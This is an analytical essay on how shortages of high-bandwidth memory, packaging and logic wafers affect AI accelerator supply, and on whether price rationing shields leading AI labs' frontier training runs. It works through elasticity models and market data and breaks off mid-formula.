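# Price rationing and frontier AI training runs when chip supply falls short

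## The argument that rich labs are shielded from chip shortages

A small number of factories, mostly in East Asia, make the parts for nearly all the specialised chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. People who forecast AI progress therefore have to consider what happens when these factories fall short. If a lack of memory or packaging capacity cut the output of AI chips by 20% for one year, would the largest training run of that year also shrink by 20%?

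One argument is that when chips are scarce, their price rises, the companies with the most money and the most to gain keep buying, and other buyers go without. On this view, the richest AI labs lose well under 20% of the computing power ("compute") they had planned on, their biggest projects lose even less, and a forecaster who applies the whole supply loss to AI progress overstates the delay. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. Its parts appear in market commentary, estimates of who holds which chips, and forecasting models, and the evidence for them varies considerably in quality.

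### What a shortage takes away

An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists three uses for accelerators: research, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. A frontier training run is the final training of one of the largest models of its time, excluding the many experiments that come before it. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers or inside the lab. Because accelerators differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

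Every accelerator of this kind needs three inputs: logic dies, which do the computing; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data; and advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. The main version of this packaging, CoWoS from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. None of the three inputs can replace another, so if the industry has logic for 100 accelerators, packaging for 95 and memory for 80, it ships 80 and the spare processors sit unused. Memory has recently been the scarce input, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) reports that AI demand for HBM had caused shortages across several industries by September 2026.

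The 20% in the forecaster's question is a loss of compute flow, the new accelerators delivered in a period. Labs train on the compute stock, all the accelerators in operation at one time, which falls short by a smaller percentage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, with cumulative sales reaching about 20 million H100e by the end of the year. If a stock would have grown from 100 units to 300 in a year, losing a fifth of the 200 new units would leave it at 260, 13% short of the plan. With the same cut, a lab that had expected to grow from 100 units to 400 would end at 340, 15% short. Faster-growing labs are more exposed because new chips make up more of their compute.

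Chips already running soften a one-year supply shock for every buyer that has them, regardless of wealth. Forecasters should account for this before considering the effect of bidding.

The pass-through ratio isolates the effect of bidding. It is a buyer's percentage loss of compute divided by the percentage loss of total supply, with both measured as flows or both as stocks. If factories deliver 80 units instead of 100, and the leading labs buy 27 instead of the 30 they had planned, the labs lose 10% while total supply falls 20%, so their ratio is 0.5. Everyone else gets 53 units instead of the planned 70, a loss of 24% and a ratio of about 1.2. Weighted by planned purchases, the ratios must average 1, because the buyers' losses add up to the total loss. A forecaster who cuts every buyer's compute by 20% is assuming a ratio of 1 for each of them.

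The argument applies only to a partial supply shock, a temporary loss of some, but not most, of the accelerators that factories would have made. If output falls by 90% instead, the same accounting leaves ten units. The labs that wanted 30 could buy all ten and would still lose two thirds of their planned purchases, so their ratio could not go below 0.74 however much they paid.

A war over Taiwan is the usual example of a shock on that scale. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does roughly 90% of the world's advanced chip fabrication, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that a Chinese invasion would cut off the West's access to new AI chips. In the podcast interview *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the world to be adding hundreds of gigawatts of AI data centres a year by the end of the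 decade, but thinks the loss of Taiwan would reduce that to perhaps 10 or 20. Rich labs could still bid for time on existing accelerators outside the war zone, but they could not grow nearly as much as they had planned. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* fairly complains that AI forecasters seldom say whether they have allowed for such a war, and the shielding argument does not resolve that complaint.

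### The five premises

For a partial shock, the argument needs five things to be true:

1. A shortage of accelerators raises their price.
2. When the price rises, leading labs cut their purchases by less than other buyers do.
3. Other buyers hold enough compute for the labs to displace them.
4. Labs give their largest training runs priority over their other uses of compute.
5. The largest training runs are what drives AI progress.

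Patel comes closest to connecting the market steps. In the March 2026 interview, he said that as shorter contracts for older accelerators ran out, the AI labs were the buyers most willing to pay. Some had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, on machines that cost about $1.40 an hour to deploy over a five-year life, which could crowd out other customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk, similarly concludes that chip components sometimes run short, but major AI companies can sustain their compute growth in the near term by capturing large fractions of the world's chips. Both claims are about who gets compute and leave open what a lab then does with it, which premises 4 and 5 address.

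Market data leave little doubt that chip shortages raise prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI was surging over the same months, so these figures cannot show how much prices would rise if chip output fell by a fifth and demand stayed the same. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the supply of compute as highly inelastic, so it responds little to price in the short run. In the model, the cost of rapid expansion rises with an exponent of 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital. This is a reasoned assumption about fabs and lithography machines, not a measurement.

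Premise 1 also assumes that price determines who gets chips. Under price rationing, the price of a scarce good rises until some buyers drop out or buy less. The alternative is non-price allocation, by contract, queue, quota or the seller's choice, which was common in early 2026. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for a modest cluster of H100s or H200s, half were completely sold out. Companies that rent out accelerators on demand tend to keep prices fixed for long periods, so a customer may find the price unchanged but no machines available.

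Premise 2 requires only that the labs' price elasticity of demand be lower than other buyers', not that it be zero. This elasticity is the percentage by which a buyer cuts purchases when the price rises by one percent. If every buyer were equally reluctant to cut back, the price would rise sharply, all would lose the same percentage of their purchases, and the labs would pay far more for a pass-through ratio of exactly 1.

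SemiAnalysis calls the demand behind rental prices "relatively inelastic (for now)", on the ground that AI tools may return five to ten times their cost. This supports premise 1 more than premise 2, because the high returns go to AI users in general, including those who use models from the leading labs' smaller competitors. A proper test would track purchases by labs and by other buyers through the same price rise. The public evidence consists of reported deals, funding rounds, revenue figures and analysts' accounts. SemiAnalysis is a good source on prices because it surveys more than a hundred market participants for its price index, but it also sells the resulting data and arranges some rentals itself.

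Rich labs can avoid a chip shortage by outbidding other users only if those users account for enough of the world's AI compute. Although the companies disclose little, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. Adding xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably still left the total under half. The rest likely went to smaller model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and uses such as image generation and the recommender systems that choose what people see on social media. These other users therefore had enough compute to absorb a 20% supply shock at that date.

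The labs have less supply to bid away from other buyers as their own share grows. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two labs start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples. Within five years, they use about 80% of the total. If labs were buying 80% of new chips and output fell by 20%, they could avoid a cut only if every other buyer got none.

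AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, the product of 2.25-fold growth in the world's stock and 1.5-fold growth in the company's share. The forecast therefore already assumes that the leader displaces other buyers before any shortage begins. To be shielded from a shortage, the leader would have to displace them faster than forecast, because the displacement already assumed can't also make up for the missing chips.

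Evidence on premise 4 would have to come from inside the labs, and little of it is public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. It adds that a lab with a million H100e could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A large lab therefore has other uses it could cut before touching its main run, though frontier runs have grown since GPT-4 and the margin is smaller than "dozens" suggests. These figures show that a lab could protect its main run, but not whether it would choose to.

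If a rich lab also shielded its largest training run from internal cuts, the protection would compound. Suppose chip supply falls by 20%, the lab loses 10% of its compute, and its managers limit the largest run's loss to 4%. The pass-through ratio, which is the percentage loss of compute divided by the percentage fall in supply, is then 0.5 for the lab and 0.2 for the run.

Premise 5 is the weakest as worded. The relevant evidence comes from models of AI progress, and several of these give experiments a separate role. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR of how long a software task an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. In their model the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms, and A improves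 faster when the lab spends more compute on experiments, E. If training and experiments keep the same proportions, then after a short adjustment

d log Y / dt = c × d log(E + C) / dt

where c is a constant. Halve the growth rate of a lab's research compute, which is experiments and training together, and the growth rate of the time horizon halves too.

This partly supports the shielding argument, because the forecast uses one lab's compute (OpenAI's in the paper) and its equation does not include world chip output. But the forecast depends on the sum E + C. A lab that took compute from its experiments for its largest run would get its big model on schedule but make slower algorithmic progress afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits that progress, and they call the assumption contestable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*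 (2025) describes how *GATE* and an earlier model by Tom Davidson also treat experiment compute, the compute that runs AI systems doing research, and training compute as distinct inputs.

A safer version of premise 5 would therefore be that the leading labs' research compute drives progress. Premise 4 would then need to be that labs shield all their research, including experiments, which leaves inference as the main thing to cut. How many months of delay a given loss causes is a separate calculation that depends on how long the shortage lasts.

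Three things limit how far money protects a lab from a chip shortage. First, long-term agreements, which reserve supply for several years and often require payment in advance, commit much of the cloud compute a lab might otherwise bid for, although they also protect labs that signed early. Second, most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, so a hyperscaler (one of the largest owners of data centres, namely Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) may prefer to keep scarce accelerators for its own products or for another customer. Third, inference competes with research for chips within each lab. Patel estimated in March 2026 that Anthropic needed about four more gigawatts to serve the next ten months of revenue growth, even with no growth in its research fleet.

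## How scarce memory or packaging reduces chip output

Shocks to chip supply usually start with a fault or shortage that reduces the supply of one input, such as memory, packaging capacity or processor wafers (the silicon discs on which a factory prints many chips at once). Output of finished accelerators may then fall by the same proportion, by less, or not at all. A forecaster who learns that output of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will drop by 20% has to work out how many accelerators will be lost before asking who gets the remaining chips.

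### The scarcest part sets the output

For any one design of accelerator, the parts go together in fixed proportions, so

A = min(D, H / s, P)

where A is the number of accelerators a company can finish in a period, D is the number for which it has working processor dies, H is its supply of HBM stacks, s is the number of stacks on each accelerator, and P is the number of packages the packaging lines can complete. The H100 has room for six stacks, but its main versions ship with five enabled, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from a policy institute. For those versions s is 5.

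In an illustrative case, a company has dies for 120 such accelerators and receives 500 HBM stacks, enough for 100. Its HBM deliveries then fall by 20%, to 400 stacks, enough for 80. The effect on output depends on the packaging lines and on how many spare stacks the company has in store.

| Packaging available for | Spare stacks in store | Output before | Output after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
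| 110 accelerators | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 90 accelerators | 0 | 90 | 80 | 11% |
| 80 accelerators | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0% |
| 110 accelerators | 50 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| 110 accelerators | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

With packaging for 110, memory is the scarcest part before the shock, so the whole memory loss reduces chip output. With packaging for only 80, the company already had 100 more stacks than it could use, so losing them doesn't reduce output. Predicting the damage when a part is "sold out" therefore also requires knowing how much slack there was in the other parts.

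Real stocks of memory are small. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the group's data on chip components, gives Nvidia's raw materials as $3.8 billion in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to GPUs and assumes that about half of the GPU raw materials is HBM, or roughly $1.4 billion. Nvidia used about $24 billion of HBM in 2025, including about $8 billion in the last quarter by the same estimates, so the stock would last two or three weeks at that quarter's rate. If Nvidia used all of it, it could make up a 20% shortfall for about three months. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's range for the HBM share runs from 30% to 70%, and higher production in 2026 would use up the same stock sooner.

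A drop in HBM deliveries also takes time to reduce accelerator shipments, because memory enters the package about eight weeks before the finished accelerator ships. A one-month fault at a memory plant might barely affect a year's output, but a shortage that lasts all year would noticeably reduce it.

Each chip design needs memory, dies and packaging in fixed proportions, but a company sells several designs with different proportions. Of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B300 carries 288 GB of HBM and the B200 carries 192 GB. The memory for two B300s would be enough for three B200s, if Nvidia had the dies and packaging for the extra chip. Chip designers have instead been putting more memory on each chip (the H100 had 80 GB), which is a large part of why memory became scarce. Poor packaging yields make it scarcer still, because when a package fails, its memory is scrapped along with the dies.

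### Memory makers can take wafers from phones and PCs

HBM consists of vertical stacks of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. SemiAnalysis describes the typical stack of the H100's time as eight layers of DRAM on top of a base die that acts as a controller, with connections running up through the silicon. The production lines used for HBM also make standard DRAM for servers, PCs and consumer electronics. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have to divide their wafers between HBM and standard DRAM, so the bidding for scarce accelerators begins at the memory plants, months before the accelerators are sold.

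Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E, the version of HBM on Blackwell chips, takes about three times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory for the same number of bits. At that rate, the wafers used for the 288 GB on one B300 could have made about 864 GB of DDR5, as much memory as 108 phones with 8 GB each.

This shared pool can absorb a shock. Suppose a memory maker processes 100 wafers a week, 25 for HBM and 75 for everything else, and an accident shuts a fifth of its wafer capacity. If it keeps HBM at 25, the other products fall from 75 to 55, a loss of 27%, and accelerator output does not change. The pass-through ratio from the previous section doesn't capture this protection, because it starts from a loss of accelerators and none occurs here. If the accident instead hits the lines that stack and bond the HBM, extra wafers don't help, and accelerator output falls with HBM output wherever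 memory is the scarcest part.

A maker also has to want to keep its wafers on HBM, and price forecasts for 2026 make that less certain. Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, collected analysts' forecasts in January. The analysts expected conventional DRAM prices to rise by 116% at Samsung, 78% at SK Hynix and 54% at Micron, but HBM prices to rise by only 8%, 1% and 22%, respectively.

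Suppose a gigabyte of HBM starts at five times the price of a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Because it uses three times the wafer area, a wafer of HBM brings in about 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of ordinary memory. After the price changes forecast for Samsung, it would bring in about 0.8 times as much, even before the cost of stacking. Samsung would then have good reason to move wafers back to memory for phones and PCs, unless AI buyers raised their bids or multi-year contracts kept the wafers in HBM production.

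AI buyers have plenty of room to pay more for memory. According to Epoch AI's component data, an H200 costs about $3,480 to make, and Epoch AI's sales estimates use a price of $25,000 for H100s and H200s. If memory is half of the manufacturing cost, doubling the HBM price adds about 7% to the price of the chip. Memory makes up a much larger part of the price of a cheap phone, so phone makers are less able to bear a price rise. This difference is the best reason to expect accelerators to keep their wafers in a shortage, and it does not depend on how rich any particular lab is.

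### The memory shortage of 2026

Events have broadly followed this pattern. Jishnu and Ansari report that all three makers were diverting capacity to higher-margin HBM, and that this tightened supplies of conventional DRAM. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says that demand for AI chips had already driven up prices for smartphones, cars and games consoles in 2025. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* reports that memory was tightening for device makers and for companies buying ordinary office hardware, and that Micron's HBM was sold out through 2026.

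Micron estimated that the world HBM market nearly doubled, from about $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. At SK Hynix, HBM rose from roughly 30% of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2024 to 40% in the fourth. Its share of wafers would have been lower, since a wafer of HBM then earned more than a wafer of other DRAM.

These figures support the claim that AI demand displaces other memory buyers, with two reservations. First, price forecasts do not measure how many bits phone and PC makers gave up, and they would look much the same if those companies had paid more and bought nearly as much. Second, some of the supply that American chip designers gained in 2025 came from export law rather than price. Epoch AI notes that Chinese customers were large buyers of HBM until the United States restricted sales to them in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million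 stacks that month, just before the restrictions took effect.

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon can now get little more HBM by outbidding other buyers. Together they took about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024, about 90% in 2025, and nearly all of it in the second half of 2025. Any further increase has to come from converting wafers to HBM or building plants.

Memory makers cannot quickly switch production from phone memory to HBM, even if buyers offer a higher price. They need dies designed for stacking and equipment to cut the vertical connections and bond the layers. The stacks must then pass qualification, in which the chip designer tests them before agreeing to use them. Qualification can delay a product that the factory can already make. Epoch AI lists shifting HBM3E qualification dates and a reported fall in shipments in the first quarter of 2025 among the reasons HBM supply grew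 so unevenly.

New plants take longer still. Micron's executives warned in September 2026 that meaningful new memory supply may not begin to arrive until 2028, as Liang (2026) reports in *Micron*. Meanwhile, the company has been getting more out of its existing clean rooms in Taiwan and has made a deal with the Taiwanese manufacturer Powerchip for more DRAM capacity. Some large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. Such offers make sense because the industry has a history of gluts, and Howell raises the risk that the current boom will also end in overcapacity. A maker that fears this will build less than its customers would like unless they share the risk.

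For a shock lasting a year, forecasters should treat the number of memory wafers as nearly fixed. Memory makers can shift wafers between products, as far as their stacking lines allow, but they cannot add many.

### Packaging has few other users

TSMC has no market like phones from which to divert CoWoS capacity. *Methodology* estimates that the four designers used about 87% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, while a separate Epoch AI calculation puts the figure at over 90%. In the first quarter of that year, when packaging was scarcest, they used 99%. The remainder may not all be available, since according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* it may include chips from designers it does not track, unused capacity, stock held by partners, or error in the estimates.

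Suppose TSMC has 100 units of packaging capacity and AI chips take 90. If a fire removes 20 units, AI buyers can't get more than 80 however much they offer, so they lose at least 11% of their supply. If some of the other ten units were also used for AI chips, from companies such as Meta or Microsoft, the loss to AI as a whole is closer to 20%. In the memory example above, losing a fifth of the wafers didn't reduce AI buyers' supply at all.

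A higher price for packaging therefore does much less to increase AI chip output than a higher price for memory. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes one possible rise. It would send more money to TSMC and might decide which AI chips get made, but it would release hardly any capacity from other industries. The richest labs could still fare better than smaller AI companies, but the shortfall would fall entirely on the AI industry.

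Switching suppliers helps only a little in the short run because the designer has to adapt the package and test it again, which is feasible for next year's chip but much harder for one already in production. Even TSMC's own lines are not fully interchangeable. In mid-2025, stocks built up for the older CoWoS-S while CoWoS-L, which Blackwell needs, stayed in short supply. Chip designers have still turned to outside firms. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes the overflow reaching other foundries and assembly companies. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) names Amkor and UMC among those gaining orders, with Intel's packaging as another alternative.

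TSMC can expand packaging faster than memory makers can expand memory production. The company does not publish its packaging capacity, but analysts put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses 90,000 to 110,000 and AsiaAI.FYI gives 130,000. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 from the market researcher TrendForce. Even the lowest of these estimates is about six times the capacity at the end of 2023. TSMC plans to reach 260,000 by 2028. Equipment for the lines reportedly takes up to eight months to arrive, so packaging capacity lost in January could be partly restored by the end of the year, while lost memory capacity would probably take longer.

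Epoch AI calls logic wafers, which are used to make processors, a "softer constraint" because AI designers take a small share and could expand it by outbidding other customers. AI chips took only about 10% to 12% of the world's most advanced logic wafers in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more wafers of the 3-nanometre family than all four AI designers together. If AI takes 10 wafers out of 100 and supply falls by 20, the other customers could absorb the whole loss by cutting their use from 90 to 70.

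That margin is shrinking as AI chips move to newer processes. Nvidia's Rubin generation uses 3-nanometre wafers, for which it competes directly with Apple, and Apple is less likely to give up supply than a maker of cheap phones. The example also assumes that only wafers are in short supply. Most of TSMC's factories, including its packaging lines, are in Taiwan, so an earthquake or a blockade would disrupt packaging too.

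### What is scarce in late 2026

Memory is the most likely limit on accelerator output in late 2026, with packaging and advanced logic close behind. In May, Epoch AI judged that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had replaced packaging as the main bottleneck during 2025 and expected the shortage to last through 2027. TechSoda uses evidence about packaging to make the same case. TrendForce projected that the CoWoS packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by year-end, yet customers were not getting their chips any sooner, which suggests that something other than packaging was delaying deliveries.

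Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, reports that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, described the company's CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" in July. Two months later, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that CoWoS and TSMC's two newest processes were still in short supply. Memory could still be the limit on chip output, because buyers order parts in matching quantities, so every part can be fully booked while only one limits output. Memory can also limit output of one chip while 3-nanometre wafers limit output of another.

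For a forecaster, how close the supply limits are to each other matters more than which one is lowest. When one input is far scarcer than the rest, a shock to any other input doesn't reduce output until it has used up that input's slack. When all of them are tight, there is hardly any slack, so a 20% loss of packaging would cut output by nearly 20% even if memory had been the limit before. The zero-loss rows in the table were more realistic in 2024 than they are now.

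Electricity complicates this a little. Wei also named power among the bottlenecks in June (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers*). If new chips would have sat in a warehouse waiting for a grid connection, losing some of them does not immediately reduce the compute in use. The chip data can't show how common this is, because they count accelerators when companies sell them.

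### Output has kept growing

The shortage has not reduced the world's output of accelerators. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Shipments of Google's TPUs also rose quickly during the shortage. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, some 65% more than in the previous quarter. Their combined computing power rose even more, doubling over the same period, because the newer chips were more powerful.

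Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, but companies were rushing to buy H100s that year after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the slowdown can't all be attributed to scarce parts. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown since 2024, though it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter.

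The shortage has made chip output grow less than it would have if supply had met what buyers were willing to pay for. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for the output of AI models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Nobody can observe how many accelerators the industry would have made with unlimited memory. TrendForce's figure of a 10% to 20% gap gives a rough idea of the shortfall, but it covers only packaging and may be too high, because buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for tend to ask for more than they need.

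At the present rate of growth, a partial shock would usually slow the growth of output without reversing it. If output was due to grow 2.5-fold in a year and factories lost 20% of the planned amount, they would still make twice as much computing power as the year before. They would have to lose more than 60% for output to fall below the previous year's. Some of the growth comes from better designs, which get more computing power from each wafer and stack of memory, and this part would continue even if the supply of parts stopped growing.

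## How a price rise divides a smaller supply

If sellers let the price of accelerators rise in a shortage, it rises until buyers have cut their combined orders by the size of the shortfall. How much each buyer cuts depends on its price elasticity of demand.

Suppose buyer i normally takes a share sᵢ of new accelerators, counting those that a cloud company installs on its behalf, and has an elasticity of eᵢ. Supply falls by a fraction d and the price rises by a fraction p. Buyer i then cuts its purchases by eᵢ × p, which lowers total demand by sᵢ × eᵢ × p. These reductions have to add up to d, so

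p = d / E, where E = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + …

E is the market's average elasticity, weighted by how much each buyer normally purchases. Buyer i loses a fraction d × eᵢ / E of its planned chips. Dividing that fraction by d gives the buyer's pass-through ratio, eᵢ / E.

A buyer that is less sensitive to price than the average buyer therefore cuts its purchases by a smaller percentage than the market as a whole. Wealth does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if it makes the buyer less sensitive to price.

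Suppose supply falls by 20%, and the leading labs have an elasticity of 0.3 while all other buyers have an elasticity of 1.2. These elasticities are illustrative rather than measured.

| | Labs normally buy 30% | Labs normally buy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average elasticity E | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Price rise | 21.5% | 41.7% |
| Labs' loss | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Other buyers' loss | 25.8% | 50% |
| Labs' pass-through ratio | 0.32 | 0.63 |

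The labs are equally determined to buy in both columns, but their loss nearly doubles in the second because there are fewer other buyers to displace. When labs take 30 chips out of 100, the others can give up 18 and still have 52. When labs take 80, the others give up half of their planned purchases, which frees only 10 chips. As the labs' share approaches 100%, their pass-through ratio approaches 1, whatever their elasticity.

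The formula is a linear approximation, accurate for small shocks but less accurate for large ones. If each elasticity stays constant as the price rises, the exact result in the first case is a price rise of 28%, with losses of 7.1% for the labs and 25.5% for the others. For a 50% loss of supply, the formula gives a price rise of 54% and a loss of 16% for the labs, while the exact figures are 125% and 22%. For a partial shock, the formula is roughly right about the division of chips but can greatly underestimate the price.

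Elasticities may also change as the price rises. *AI for AI* (2026), a model of electricity supply for data centres, splits demand into hyperscalers and traditional users in much the same way. At its starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, its demand curves imply elasticities of 0.5 for hyperscalers and 0.75 for traditional users. At $60, hyperscalers would keep 56% of their original demand and traditional users only 25%, and at $70 traditional users would stop buying. If chip demand had this shape, bigger price rises would favour large buyers even more. But the curves were chosen to make hyperscalers less responsive, so they aren't evidence that hyperscalers are.

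### A large budget is not enough

A lab with a fixed dollar budget for chips has an elasticity of 1. If the price rises 10%, it can buy roughly 10% fewer chips, whether its budget is $50,000 or $50 billion.

If the labs in the first case all had fixed budgets, the average elasticity would be 1.14 and the price would rise by 17.5%. The labs would then lose 17.5% of their chips instead of 6.5%, and the other buyers would lose 21%. The labs would lose slightly less only because the other buyers are assumed to have an elasticity above 1. If those buyers had fixed budgets too, everyone would lose 20%.

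A small lab with a fixed budget could do worse than the overall market. If its rivals' elasticity stayed at 0.3 and the price rose by 21.5%, the lab would lose about 21.5% of its chips, slightly more than the fall in total supply.

Shielding therefore requires labs to spend more when prices rise. With constant elasticities, the labs in the first case spend 19% more in total for 7% fewer chips. If they normally buy 80% of the supply, they spend 41% more for 14% fewer. A rich lab that has already committed all its money can't do this, but a poorer one with willing investors might be able to.

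Some of the largest buyers raised their budgets in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed $25 billion of a planned $190 billion in capital spending to higher prices for memory and other components. Without that $25 billion, Microsoft would have been able to buy about 13% less. Meta raised its planned spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion and cited component prices, particularly for memory, as a reason.

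*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending guidance of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion in October, up from about $640 billion in January. Microsoft has lowered its guidance since the spring, to $170 billion, but it attributed the latest $5 billion cut to delayed deliveries of outside capacity, which suggests a shortage of supply more than a reluctance to spend.

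This spending shows that big buyers do not hold their budgets fixed when prices rise, but not how low their elasticity is, because growing demand for AI would have caused some of the increase anyway. The budgets also belong to hyperscalers, which serve many customers besides the leading labs.

Companies also face limits on how much money they can add. According to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026), Meta's capital spending now exceeds the cash its business generates, as it does at some of its peers, and its share price fell after it reported this in October. A company in that position has to draw on savings or outside finance to meet the next price rise.

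Some less committed buyers cut back, as buyers with a high elasticity do. In early 2026, server makers raised their prices by more than component costs had risen, and SemiAnalysis found that some cloud operators slowed or abandoned planned deployments because the expected returns had shrunk. The leading labs did not necessarily gain from this, because cloud operators rent their machines to others. When an operator cancels a cluster, its would-be tenants lose out, and some of them may be labs.

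### When labs bid against each other

The model so far treats the labs as one buyer, but they compete with each other for the same chips. A lab that refuses to cut back may take chips from a rival lab as easily as from a maker of image generators.

If a lab normally buys 10% of the chip supply and has a demand elasticity of 0.3, while every other buyer has an elasticity of 1.2, a 20% cut in supply raises the price by 18% and the lab buys 5.4% fewer chips. If two rivals of the same size also have an elasticity of 0.3, the price rises by 21.5% and the lab buys 6.5% fewer. If every buyer has an elasticity of 0.3, they all buy 20% fewer.

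In that last case, the bidding only transfers money to the sellers, and no buyer gets a larger share of the chips than before. With constant elasticities, the price would more than double, and the sellers would collect about 68% more revenue for a fifth fewer chips. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) likewise says that companies running AI models "cannot simply buy their way to growth" when the supply of hardware is fixed, and have to get more work out of each chip instead.

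The sellers are well placed to keep the extra revenue because buyers have few other suppliers. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, measures concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100, and a single firm supplies about 86% of accelerators. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the resulting profits as scarcity rents, which come from the shortage and may shrink as competing chips appear.

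One lab can be shielded even when the labs as a group are not. In the second case, labs buy 80% of the supply. If there are eight labs of equal size and one lowers its elasticity from 0.3 to 0.1, its loss falls from 12.5% to 4.3%. The other seven labs each lose 13.0%, and buyers outside the group lose 52%. Nearly half of the chips the first lab saves come from the other labs, and the rest come from the outside buyers.

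Anthropic's 2026 deal with xAI moved compute from one lab to another in this way. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price. The deal gave Anthropic a great deal of compute without increasing the frontier labs' total, because xAI is a frontier lab and already owned the machines.

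Forecasters therefore need to decide whose compute matters to their question. When a model of a given size is first trained depends on which of the labs close to training one is best shielded from the price rise. The pace of research across the frontier depends more on the frontier labs as a group, which can gain chips only from buyers outside the group.

The model also assumes that the price rises far enough to match demand to supply. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) notes that H100 prices rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 in the 2023 shortage, but argues that Nvidia largely sets the price of its chips. If a dominant seller keeps its price below the market-clearing level, quotas or queues determine who gets the chips, rather than the elasticities.

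### Prices compared with equal cuts

If every buyer in the first case had to take the same 20% cut, the labs would get 24 of the original 100 chips and everyone else would get 56. Under price rationing, the labs get 28 and the others get 52. Bidding therefore moves four chips to the labs, which gives them about 17% more than an equal cut would and everyone else about 7% less.

Economists have long argued about whether prices send scarce goods to the people who need them most or to the people with the most money. Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, worked out when each side is right. In his model a consumer facing price p buys

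x = A − Bλp + ε

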